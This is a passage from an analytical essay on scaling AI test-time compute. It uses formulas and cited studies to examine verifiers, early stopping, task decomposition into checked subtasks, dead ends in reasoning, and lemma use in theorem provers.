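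Training the verifier and making it larger also help. On an easier set of 184 geometry problems with a pass@16 of 79.3%, Yue and Qu got 42.9% from a plain vote, 53.4% when a trained verifier with 7 billion parameters weighted the votes, and 57.6% with one with 32 billion parameters. They also tried a generative verifier, a language model that writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict. Out of 125 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, it rated the correct answer higher in 85, both the same in 26 and the wrong answer higher in 14. Other changes helped on one set of problems and hurt on another, and none consistently closed the gap to pass@16.

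These verifiers are small by the standards of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current models check answers. They do show that progress depends on the kind of question. When a formal checker exists, f is already close to zero, but otherwise the people running the system have to decide how to divide a budget between more answers and more checking.

Iyengar proposes to make this decision from a small trial on questions with known answers. The method, SPLIT, estimates how p and the verifier's error rates vary across questions, puts these estimates into the success formula and picks the best plan for the budget. In tests on new questions, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case.

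In one test, one model repaired bugs in real software and a second judged the repairs. With one attempt per bug, submitting only repairs that the judge rated above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct repairs and no second attempt could replace them. SPLIT ignored the judge when there was one attempt, set a lenient threshold for two, and set a stricter one for four or more. A good threshold therefore depends on N, and a verifier that lowers the success rate when N is small can become useful as N grows.

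Success rates at large N are still hard to forecast. With a simulated verifier, SPLIT's predictions were off by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the early part of the curve. With real unit tests, SPLIT's advantage shrank to about half a point.

### Stopping early

If a verifier checks each run as it finishes, the system can stop at the first accepted answer. Majority voting and best-of-N with a score need an added stopping rule to stop early. Stopping early can save many runs without changing the final success rate. In the ranked-question model with a = 0.1 and a perfect verifier, a system that makes 100 attempts at each of 100 questions uses 10,000 runs and solves 70 questions. If it drops each question once solved, it solves the same 70 with about 4,000 runs in total. Using the other 6,000 on the unsolved questions raises the number solved to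 about 82.

The order of the runs also matters. *More Bang for the Buck* compares two ways of working through a list of questions of unknown difficulty. The first is to try each question until it is solved before moving on to the next. The second, called Reset and Discard, is to try every unsolved question once per round and remove the ones that get solved.

The first method can get stuck on hard questions. A question with success probability p per run takes 1/p runs to solve on average, and when failures follow a power law with tail exponent b below 1, the average of 1/p over the questions is infinite. The number of solved questions then grows only like the total number of runs to the power b, so for b = 0.3, ten times as many runs solve about twice as many questions. Reset and Discard avoids this as long as there are fresh questions to try. Each run on a fresh question succeeds with probability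 equal to the average of p, so the number of solved questions grows in proportion to the number of runs.

Working through a fixed list eventually reaches the hard questions, but the order still matters a lot. In the ranked-question model, working through the questions one at a time takes about 345 runs per question, so 10,000 runs would cover roughly a third of the list.

*More Bang for the Buck* also proves that a single try per round is best, whatever the spread of difficulty. Each failure makes it more likely that the question is hard, so the next try is more likely to succeed on a question with fewer failures. The result extends to imperfect verifiers if the false-positive rate and the share of correct answers the verifier rejects add up to less than 1, which means the verifier does better than chance.

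With false positives, however, the system also stops sampling questions that it has answered wrongly. At a = 0.1 and f = 1%, question 80 in the ranking has p = 0.2%, and if the runs continue until the verifier accepts an answer, that answer is wrong 82% of the time. Early stopping doesn't change the ceiling, but the system needs less compute to reach it.

How much computation early stopping saves depends on the questions. Iyengar simulated it on programming contest problems, with their published tests as the verifier. Stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computation. Moving the saved runs to problems that had no accepted program yet raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average. The gain was small because most of the problems were never solved by any model, so extra runs could add few new solutions.

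## When does splitting a task into verifiable parts steepen the curve?

A system that checks only finished answers throws away the correct parts of a wrong answer. If a verifier can check each subtask separately, the system can keep the correct parts and retry only the rest. The LessWrong commenter behind the ranked-question model also tried a variation with m subtasks, an accurate check for each, and no overhead from splitting the task. The score then rose roughly m times as steeply with log N, along a slightly curved line.

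### Keeping the parts that are right

In Epoch AI's ten-step problem, the model gets each step right half the time, so it needs 1,024 whole runs on average to succeed, and 709 for an even chance of success. If a verifier checks every step before the model goes on, each step takes two tries on average, so ten steps take 20 tries, which is as much computation as two whole runs. An even chance of success takes 19 tries, or 1.9 runs.

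Catching mistakes early explains only a small part of this reduction. Suppose the verifier checks every step, but the model has to restart from the first step after any mistake. It then needs ten correct steps in a row, which takes 2,046 attempted steps on average, the same as the number of coin tosses needed to get ten heads in a row. That is as much computation as about 205 full runs, a fifth of what checking only at the end requires. Keeping the verified steps reduces the computation by another factor of 100.

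For the general case, suppose a whole run succeeds with probability p and consists of m equally long, equally hard and independent subtasks. The subtask probabilities multiply to p, so each subtask succeeds with probability p^(1/m) and takes p^(-1/m) tries on average. A try costs 1/m of a run, and there are m subtasks, so the factors of m cancel:

expected cost with checked subtasks = p^(-1/m) whole runs

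Without splitting, the expected compute is 1/p runs. For p = 1/1,000, splitting the task reduces this from 1,000 runs to 32 with two subtasks, 4 with five and 2 with ten.

If the system instead gives every subtask a fixed number of tries N, it spends as much as on N whole runs, and it solves the question with probability

(1 - (1 - p^(1/m))^N)^m

At N = 1 this is simply p. Splitting helps only when the system can retry the parts.

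### A steeper line

Each subtask has log-difficulty ln(1/p)/m, so splitting moves each question's turning point on the logarithmic axis to about 1/m of its former distance from N = 1. The turning points are then m times as close together, and each tenfold increase in N passes m times as many of them. In the ranked-question model, this raises the slope for hard questions from 2.3/a to 2.3m/a questions per tenfold increase in N.

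The table gives expected scores on the 100-question test, summed over all questions. One run scores 20 in every column.

| N | a = 0.1, unsplit | a = 0.1, m = 2 | a = 0.1, m = 4 | a = 0.05, unsplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 34 | 41 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 47 | 63 | 87 | 65 |
| 30 | 58 | 83 | 99.6 | 84 |
| 100 | 70 | 97 | 100 | 97 |

Splitting each question in two has almost the same effect as halving a, because both halve the log-difficulty of the hard questions. The first tenfold increase in N adds 43 solved questions with m = 2 and 27 without splitting. That is 1.6 times as many, so "roughly m times" slightly overstates the gain on a test of this length.

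Two opposite effects bend the curve. When N is small, a hard question's chance of success is about pN if the task isn't split and about pN^m if it is, because all m parts have to succeed. The split curve therefore tends to start slowly and speed up. Later it flattens because few unsolved questions remain. With m = 2, the curve is nearly straight until about N = 30 and then flattens.

The same argument works for other spreads of difficulty. If the unsolved share falls like N^(-b) for whole runs, it falls like N^(-mb) when the system splits every question into m equal parts. For b = 0.3, ten times as many whole runs cut the unsolved share to half, while ten times as many tries on each of two equal parts cut it to a quarter.

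### Unequal parts, overhead and faulty checks

Real subtasks are rarely equally hard, and the hardest one largely determines how much compute is needed. Suppose nine of the ten steps always succeed and the tenth succeeds once in 1,024 tries. A whole run has the same p as before, but checking each step now reduces the compute needed only to about 103 runs, nearly all of it for the hard step, compared with 2 runs for equally hard steps. If a single part always contains half of a question's log-difficulty, further splitting can at most double the slope.

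Planning and checking also take computation. If they add the equivalent of c whole runs to each try at a subtask, the total computation is multiplied by 1 + mc. For ten steps and c = 0.1, the average rises from 2 runs to 4, still far below 1,024. This constant factor shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The extra computation matters most on easy questions. With p = 0.9 and the same c, sampling one whole run at a time takes the equivalent of 1.2 runs on average, while splitting into ten steps takes 2.

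The verifier's mistakes accumulate along the chain, because one wrong part that passes can spoil the whole answer. If each of ten steps succeeds half the time and the verifier's false-positive rate is 1%, an accepted step is right 99% of the time, and all ten are right 91% of the time. If a verifier with the same error rate checks only the finished answer, the ceiling from the previous section is 9%. Splitting never lowers this ceiling when the error rates are equal.

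With 1,000 such steps, the chance that every accepted step is right is about 1 in 21,000, so the false-positive rate has to fall roughly in proportion to 1/m as the number of steps, m, grows. A part may also be harder to judge than a finished product. For example, a complete program can be run, but a single function may have no tests of its own.

Solving the parts must also solve the original task. If only a share g of plans is sound, and a flaw shows up only after the model has solved all the parts, the system needs 1/g plans on average. If g is the same for every question, the result is another sideways shift of the curve. But if sound plans become rarer as questions get harder, planning acts like one more subtask, perhaps the hardest, and limits the slope in the same way.

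In formal mathematics, software can check in advance that the parts fit together. A proof in Lean may contain the word "sorry" in place of a missing piece, and Lean checks the rest of the proof. The proving system in *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) uses this to confirm that a list of subgoals would complete the proof before it tries to prove any of them. *Turing Agent* (2026) applies the same check at every level of a tree of claims and lets several agents work on independent branches at once.

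If Lean accepts the outline, the subgoals are sufficient, but some of them may be false. When Hilbert's prover fails on a subgoal, a general-purpose language model judges whether the subgoal is provable. If the model rejects the subgoal, the system returns to its outline. Common faults include omitting a condition and overlooking that Lean returns zero when subtracting natural numbers would give a negative result. A subgoal can also be true but useless, which the next section covers.

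Deciding when to give up on a plan also saves money. In *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a controller that uses failed proofs to estimate the cost and chance of success of another try. It then either continues or requests a new breakdown of the problem. On part of PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, the controller cut costs by 28.9% on average without solving fewer problems.

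### Longer tasks

So far m has been the same for every question. But if questions are hard mainly because they are long, harder questions also divide into more parts, and splitting can do more than steepen the line.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple model of length. An AI agent (a system that works through a task in many steps, often with tools) has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then falls exponentially:

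p = 2^(-t/T)

Here t is the task's length in human working time, and T is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds in 50% of attempts. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks.

With whole runs, the expected agent work for a task of length t is proportional to t × 2^(t/T), since longer tasks need more runs and each run is longer. If a verifier checks pieces of length τ, the expected work is proportional to t × 2^(τ/T). The exponent now contains the piece length instead of the task length, so the work grows only in proportion to t. With a half-life T of one hour and one-hour pieces, a ten-hour task takes 20 hours of agent work on average, compared with 10,240 for whole runs. A twenty-hour task takes 40 hours, compared with about 21 million.

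*agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from the half-life model that agents are cheaper than people only up to a sharp limit on task length. Human cost grows in proportion to length, while the agent's cost per success grows exponentially, so cheaper computation barely raises the limit. For whole runs, this follows from the formula, in which a tenfold price cut raises the limit by only 3.3 half-lives. If each piece can be checked cheaply, both costs grow in proportion to length and the limit disappears.

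Ord tested the half-life model on results from METR, an organisation that measures AI agents by the length of task they can complete. METR's suite contained 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The half-life model's exponential curve fitted the results roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more free parameter. The half-life model also predicts that the task length for an 80% success rate is about a third of the length for 50%. The measured ratio was smaller. It was about a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time (15 minutes against 59), and METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports a quarter to a sixth for AI models in general.

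In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after a new analysis fitted a Weibull curve, exp(-(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ the shape. The curve reduces to the half-life model when κ is 1. The failure rate falls as a task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that κ was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6.

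Another forum post, *on economics of a s i agents*, infers that dividing a long task among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because each fresh agent starts at the high initial failure rate. Whether this is right depends on how the parts are checked. The table applies the Weibull curve to a task that succeeds once in 1,024 full runs, and splits the task into ten equal parts, each given to a fresh agent.

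| Failure rate during a task | One part succeeds | All ten succeed at the first try | Average cost if each part is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (κ = 0.6) | 17.5% | 1 in 36 million | 5.7 runs |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 2 runs |
| Rises (κ = 2) | 93% | 1 in 2 | 1.07 runs |

When the failure rate falls over the course of a task, splitting the task without checking the parts makes results much worse. Splitting it and checking each part still reduces the number of runs needed from 1,024 to under 6, because a short part is easier than the whole task, even for an agent that starts from scratch.

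The failure rate may not fall at all. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and an average of fast and slow exponential declines falls more slowly than a single exponential. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of METR's type can rule it out, however precisely the curve is measured. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help, because if every task has its own constant failure rate, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. A falling rate would separate the two curves by more than one doubling of task length, and a rising rate by less.

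Zhao found no sign of a falling rate in METR's data, since no model's 95% interval lay entirely above one doubling. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the whole interval lay below one doubling, which suggests a rising rate. The newer release gave a similar result overall, but not on the tasks for which METR had timed people instead of estimating how long they would need. These results assume that runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty doesn't change with task length, and the data can't confirm either assumption.

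These curves are also hard to use for predicting the gain from splitting, because they compare short tasks with different, longer tasks. A one-hour piece of a ten-hour project may be much harder than a typical one-hour task. Zhao calls for experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

### A million checked steps

The derivation assumes that the success rate on a chain equals the product of the success rates on its steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this by training language models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems and then giving them chains of two to five operations. Accuracy on whole chains correlated with the product of the step accuracies, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. This supports the general pattern, though the correlation could be high even if the product were consistently too high or too low.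 In their example, each of five steps has a 30% success rate, so a whole run succeeds about once in 400 attempts, and a test with 128 runs would probably find no success. If each step were checked and retried until it succeeded, finishing the chain would take as much computation as 3.3 full runs on average.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests an extreme form of splitting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that had to write out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

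Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the new position. The system used voting instead of a verifier. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and collected the rest until one was three votes ahead of every other. It completed all the moves without a mistake.

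Their formula shows why a lead of three votes is enough. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong answers agree. An answer that leads by v votes is then right with odds of (p/(1 - p))^v to 1. With one error per 1,000 answers, about the rate in the experiment, a lead of one vote would almost certainly fail somewhere in a million moves. A lead of two gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of samples grows like s ln s. With a perfect verifier, it would be proportional to s.

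By the same formula, compute grows exponentially with the number of moves given to each call. At one error per 1,000 moves, the growth is slow at first. Pieces of 100 moves would take only about 10% more compute than single moves, while pieces of 10,000 moves would take about 22,000 times as much. Pieces therefore have to be short compared with the half-life, here about 700 moves, but by this formula, making them as short as possible saves little more. Meyerson and colleagues had a separate reason to make them that short, which is that models become less reliable as the text they work with gets longer.

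Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Errors were far more common than average on a few moves, and one move took 18 rounds of answers to settle. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well because every step has one short correct answer and the instructions included the strategy, so the experiment tested execution but not planning.

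### Proofs in pieces

Theorem provers have to find the plan themselves, and Lean gives them a nearly perfect verifier for every part. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) had a large general-purpose model write proof outlines with gaps, which a 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to fill. They collected hundreds of problems that the small prover had failed to solve whole but whose subgoals it could all prove, and joined the subgoal proofs into complete proofs.

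*MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failed proof instead of an outline. Its system replaces the innermost faulty block with "sorry", recompiles the proof, and repeats until Lean accepts what is left. Each "sorry" becomes a subgoal, and the correct parts stay. The system also needs safeguards, because a subgoal can lose a condition when it is extracted from its context, or can be identical to the problem it came from.

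The table compares models that write whole proofs with systems that use the same models to prove subgoals. The miniF2F test set has 244 problems, mostly from high-school competitions, and the 2025 Putnam competition had 12.

| Model | Test | Whole proofs | With subgoals | Splitting system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | miniF2F | 61.3% in 4 attempts, 75.0% in 8,192 | 98.4% | Hilbert |
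| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | miniF2F | 74.6% in 4 attempts, 92.2% in 8,192 | 99.2% | Hilbert |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Putnam 2025 | 0 of 12 in 32 attempts | 11 of 12 | MechMath |

In the first row, two thousand times as many whole attempts raised the small prover's score by 14 points, while placing it inside Hilbert raised it by 37. But Hilbert also adds Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger reasoner, along with a search engine for known theorems and a loop that corrects errors. A good breakdown matters at least as much as the ability to check the parts. With the weaker gpt-oss-120b as the planner, the score in the second row drops from 99.2% to 90.8%, below the 92.2% the prover reaches with 8,192 whole attempts.

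MechMath's result has a similar complication. The solved problems cost $18.50 each on average, and Qiu and colleagues don't compare this with whole attempts on the same budget. The 32 failed attempts at each problem show only that p was probably below about 9%. Two of the 11 finished proofs consist of a single lemma, which suggests that the system solved these problems by planning in ordinary language and repairing errors, without splitting them.

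The gap is clearer on PutnamBench. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives a January 2026 leaderboard on which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 of 672 problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and Hilbert solved 462 with an average budget of about 1,840. The budgets are of the same order of magnitude, although a call to Gemini costs more than a call to a small prover. Because these are single scores for different systems, they can't show whether the slope grows in proportion to m. Testing that would require varying the number of parts and the budget separately while keeping the models fixed.

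Whole proofs remain competitive on easier problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) samples complete proofs from scratch and checks each one with Lean. Its 4-billion-parameter model solved 89.8% of miniF2F in 2,048 attempts, slightly more than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved in 8,192. When training has already made the single-attempt success rate p large, splitting a proof helps less because there is little log-difficulty to divide among the parts.

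## How do dead ends flatten the curve?

The LessWrong commenter called the calculation with m subtasks unreasonable because it assumes that the model finds the shortest path to the answer and works on nothing else. In the commenter's examples, a model working on a mathematical proof may verify a true statement that doesn't advance the proof, and a model writing a program may correctly write a function that the finished program doesn't need. The commenter expected such dead ends to make the scaling "a bit worse", but didn't estimate by how much.

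A dead end passes every local check, because local checks test whether each part of a solution is correct, not whether it is useful. In the 24 Game, for example, the player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each once. With 1, 1, 1 and 8, the solution is 8 × (1 + 1 + 1). A model that starts with 8 - 1 = 7 has made no arithmetic mistake, but the remaining 7, 1 and 1 can't make more than 14.

### What wasted steps cost

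How much harm dead ends do depends on whether the wasted compute grows with difficulty and whether the system can backtrack. The formulas below are original and start from the compute needed for checked subtasks, which is p^(-1/m) whole runs.

In the mildest case, dead ends use the same share w of a system's compute on every question. Only 1 - w of the compute is useful, so every question takes 1/(1 - w) times as much compute. That is twice as much at w = 50% and ten times as much at w = 90%. Like the overhead of planning and checking, this shifts the curve to the right without changing its slope.

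Waste that grows with difficulty does flatten the curve. If dead ends multiply the cost by (1/p)^d, with d a positive constant, the total becomes

p^(-1/m) × p^(-d) = p^(-(1 + dm)/m) whole runs

A system with dead ends uses as much compute as a system without them that has only m/(1 + dm) subtasks. The table gives this effective number of subtasks. Splitting makes the line steeper by the same factor.

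| Subtasks m | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.9 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

The effective number stays below 1/d however finely the system splits the task. In the ranked-question model with a = 0.1, two subtasks without dead ends give a slope of 46 questions per tenfold increase in compute. With d = 0.5, the slope drops to 23, the same as for whole runs.

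The waste factor is a power of 1/p when hard questions are hard because they are long. Suppose the model gets each step right half the time, and one verified step in ten leads to a dead end that only shows up in the finished answer. A ten-step task then takes 5.7 whole runs on average, and a forty-step task takes 135, whereas either would take 2 without dead ends. The waste factor is (1/p)^0.15 at both lengths.

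Dead ends do the most harm when a system can't backtrack. If a share u of verified subtasks is useful and the system always builds on the first one that passes, its chance of success is at most u^m for m subtasks, however many times it tries each one. For ten subtasks, the ceiling is 90% at u = 99% and 60% at u = 95%. A verifier's false positives create a similar ceiling, but here every verdict is correct. A system that can check the finished answer and start over can exceed this ceiling, but it needs 1/u^m full runs on average.

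### Ten correct steps, half of them useless

In Epoch AI's ten-step problem, checking every step reduced the average compute needed from 1,024 full runs to the equivalent of two. This saving disappears if runs fail because of dead ends instead of incorrect steps. If every step is correct, but each has a 50% chance of leading to a dead end that can't be detected until the end of the run, the checker accepts every step. A full run still succeeds with probability 1/1,024, so the system still needs 1,024 runs on average.

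If the model also gets half its steps wrong, the checks still help with those errors. Each pass then takes as much compute as two runs, for a total of 2,048 runs, compared with about a million whole runs without checks.

Much of the loss is recoverable if a dead end shows itself sooner.

| When a dead end shows | Where the system resumes | Average cost in full passes |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | First step | 1,024 |
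| Two steps later | First step | 409 |
| Two steps later | Last useful step | about 4 |
| At once | Last useful step | 2 |

Noticing the dead end after two more steps cuts compute by a factor of 2.5 if the system has to start over. If it can return to the last useful step instead, compute falls by another factor of about 100, and each further step of delay adds only about one full pass. Returning to that step assumes that the warning identifies the step at fault. A failure at the end doesn't identify it, because any of the ten steps could have been the wrong one.

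Real tasks mix errors and dead ends. If dead ends that can't be detected until the end of an attempt account for a share s of a question's log-difficulty, splitting the task into m subtasks steepens the line by a factor of m/(1 + s(m - 1)). In the example, s = 1 and the factor is 1, so splitting has no effect on the slope. With ten subtasks and s = 0.5, the factor is 1.8.

### How much work goes into dead ends?

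*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured dead ends in the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It used logic puzzles, the 24 Game and planning problems because a program can check whether a correct solution is still reachable from any position in these tasks. A language model translated each step into a standard form, and a program rebuilt the tree of positions the reasoning visited. The table gives the share of tokens that Qwen3-8B generated at positions from which no correct solution was reachable, excluding faulty or repetitive steps.

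| Task | Reasoning finished | Reasoning hit the token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 25% | 58% |
| 24 Game | 32% | 46% |
| Planning | 50% | 65% |
| All three | 43% | 56% |

If w were constant at the values in the bottom row, compute would be multiplied by 1.8 and 2.3, which is a small shift on a logarithmic axis. But the token limits of 8,192 and 16,000 hide the worst cases, since a model that needed a hundred times as many tokens would have run out. Some of this work is also unavoidable. People solving a logic puzzle also assume that something is true, follow it to a contradiction and rule it out. And some positions are hopeless because of an earlier mistake rather than a correct but useless step.

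The direction an attempt takes still seems to matter more than the amount of sound work in it. In 441 cases, the model ran out of tokens on a question it finished in another attempt. In all but 20 of these cases, it had already written at least as many fault-free tokens as a typical finished attempt on that question.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) gives a similar figure for agents. According to an entry in its research log, based on 24,008 runs, 59.2% of tokens were wasted on dead-end exploration, which would multiply token use by 2.5. The median failed run used 113 times as many tokens as the median successful one. The entry appears to count the work in failed runs as waste, so the 59.2% probably includes ordinary errors as well as dead ends.

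No one appears to have measured the exponent d, which determines whether dead ends flatten the curve or only shift it. Measuring it would require questions with known p and budgets large enough for the hardest of them. Li and colleagues place mathematical proof and agents outside the scope of their method because in those areas it is hard to define when a position is still promising. Both of the commenter's examples come from these areas.

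### Going back

With backtracking, dead ends take extra compute instead of capping the success rate, provided that the system leaves them and returns to good branches. Qwen3-8B did neither reliably. It went back into 23% of the hopeless regions it had left, and in most of these returns it had never marked the region as closed. When it rejected a branch that could still have succeeded, it returned to that branch in about a fifth of cases on the logic puzzles and the 24 Game, and in 1.5% on the planning problems.

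A dead end can also lower accuracy after the model has left it. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had another language model draw the reasoning of ten models as graphs and mark the abandoned branches. For all ten models, attempts with a larger share of abandoned steps were less often correct. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this, because they compared 16 attempts at each question. When they edited the failed branches out of incorrect attempts, accuracy rose substantially. A failed branch stays in the text that the model reads as it continues, and it seems to bias the next steps. The ten-step calculation leaves out this effect, so it is too optimistic for models that backtrack within one long text.

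Backtracking also uses compute that could go to fresh attempts. Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared it with best-of-N sampling under a fixed compute budget. Backtracking did worse on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle similar to the 24 Game, and better on Sudoku. They attribute the poor CountDown results partly to training on fixed examples of search, which can lock a model into an inefficient strategy.

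### Judging a position before the end

A system could avoid most dead ends if it could estimate how promising a partial solution is. In the ten-step example, a heuristic that raises the share of useful steps from 50% to 70% cuts the average number of passes from 1,024 to 35, and a heuristic that raises the share to 90% cuts the average to 2.9.

A participant in a LessWrong discussion of o3 similarly argued that search is only as good as the heuristic that picks its directions. Trying a hundred random strategies would do little to prove a theorem that many mathematicians have failed to prove. The participant imagined candidate lines of reasoning with a true quality between 0 and 100, which the heuristic estimates with some error. If the best two have qualities of 99.6 and 99.4, an error of 0.5 makes the choice between them a matter of luck, while an error of 0.05 is small enough to identify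 the better one.

A more refined heuristic can therefore make use of more candidates. If qualities are spread evenly, neighbours among N candidates are about 100/N apart, so a heuristic with an error of 0.5 starts to misrank the top candidates at around 200 candidates, and one with an error of 0.05 at around 2,000. Adding candidates beyond that point helps little. The participant's account of how o3 works was a guess, later weakened by rumours that o3 only took the most common answer from many separate attempts, but the argument about heuristics doesn't depend on o3.

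Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested such estimates with two 7-billion-parameter models in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their system wrote several candidates for each next step, kept the partial solutions with the highest scores and permanently discarded the rest. This guided search beat repeated sampling when each produced a single finished solution per problem, but its lead disappeared as the number of solutions grew. On MATH, a search guided by estimated chances of success fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 percentage points at 32.

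The guided search fell furthest behind on the hardest questions, where guidance should help most. With 32 solutions, it trailed by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 on the hardest, even though the comparison favoured it by letting it generate eight candidates per step for every solution it kept.

Between 77% and 89% of the failed searches had discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. A search that keeps a good path with 95% probability at each of ten selections can't succeed more than 60% of the time, whereas repeated sampling has no such limit. Even if each run has only a 5% chance of success, repeated sampling passes 60% after 18 runs.

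Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in geometry with the theorem prover *Seed-Prover*. They trained a model to estimate how many steps remained in a proof, but found that its large errors could make an extensive search worse, and left it out of the final system. These are small or specialised models from 2025, and better estimates would raise the ceiling. But a search over more steps also needs more reliable estimates, because the overall chance of keeping a good path is the product of the chances at each step.

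### Planning, and the lemmas nobody uses

A plan can connect each part of a problem to the goal before work on that part begins. The theorem prover in *Aristotle* (2025) first uses a language model to write an informal proof, rewrites this as a series of lemmas (smaller results on the way to the theorem) with very short proofs, and translates the lemma statements into Lean. It tries to prove these lemmas before it attempts the theorem. The informal proofs typically contain gaps and the translations contain errors, but enough of the lemmas are useful that the prover does better than it would with search alone.

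Planning of this kind requires a rough idea of the whole proof. Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach for problems their model couldn't solve in ordinary language. In its most compute-intensive setting, Seed-Prover starts with about 5,000 conjectures about a problem, such as that a function never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each one. After days of computation, it has several thousand proved facts. It ranks them and passes only a few hundred to the final stage, where it attempts the main proof.

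Three problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad required this setting, which uses the most compute, and the system finished one of them only after the deadline. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the few hundred lemmas appear in the finished proofs, so the share of useful ones is unknown. They note that the lemmas the system rarely proved were often the crucial ones, so dropping difficult lemmas to save compute might remove the ones it needed. The successor described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) stores each lemma as soon as Lean accepts it, which avoids proving the same lemma twice but doesn't ensure that the lemma is relevant.

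Formal mathematics offers a way to check whether a lemma is useful. The statement "True" is a valid lemma, but assuming it makes no theorem easier to prove. *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a system for another proof language that reverses the usual order. It first tests whether an automatic proof method can use a conjecture to make progress on the goal, and only then tries to prove the conjecture. The test works when a short automatic argument connects the conjecture to the goal, but it would presumably reject a lemma that becomes useful only ten steps later.

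*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) uses a weaker safeguard. Its planner must list the theorems each new lemma is meant to help prove and look for an existing lemma to reuse. The list is a forecast and doesn't guarantee that the lemma will help.

The best available figures on lemma use come from proofs about C programs, including parts of the Linux kernel. In *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026) built LemmaNet, which proposes lemmas both before and during a proof. It proved 364 of 941 statements.

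| Lemmas used in the finished proof | Proofs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 42% |
| Only lemmas proposed beforehand | 95 | 26% |
| Only lemmas proposed during the proof | 60 | 16% |
| Both | 57 | 16% |

Only a small fraction of the lemmas that the system proposed before starting a proof appeared directly in one. It proposed fewer lemmas during the proof, but these were often useful immediately, probably because the unfinished proof showed what was missing. Lemmas mattered most on the harder statements. Of the 78 statements that no competing system proved, 69 needed at least one lemma.

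Unused lemmas don't necessarily waste much compute. Proposing lemmas beforehand cost $0.12 per statement on one set of problems and $0.17 on the other, while the proof itself cost $0.36 and $1.03. If all of these lemmas had been useless, w would have been 25% and 14%, and they would have raised the cost by at most a third. Most of the lemmas were easy to prove, so these figures may not apply to research mathematics, where a single useless lemma can take days.

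Lemmas can also distract the system. Zhao and colleagues examined 25 statements that LemmaNet failed to prove but the simpler system it builds on did prove. In seven of them, LemmaNet spent too many steps adapting and proving new lemmas, while the simpler system found and applied a similar existing lemma.

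## Does thinking longer scale like trying again?

Best-of-N sampling assumes independent runs, so a failed run doesn't affect the next one. A reasoning model can also spend extra compute on one longer chain of reasoning. Later ideas in that chain depend on earlier ones, which can make them better or worse than ideas from a fresh start.

### How earlier failures help and hurt

Suppose a question has 100 equally plausible approaches, only one works, and trying an approach always shows whether it works. Independent runs choose at random and sometimes repeat a failed approach, so they need 100 tries on average. A chain of thought that never repeats an approach needs about 50, so memory alone only halves the number of tries. The reduction is much larger if failures also give information about the untried approaches. If each failure rules out half of the remaining approaches, seven tries are enough.

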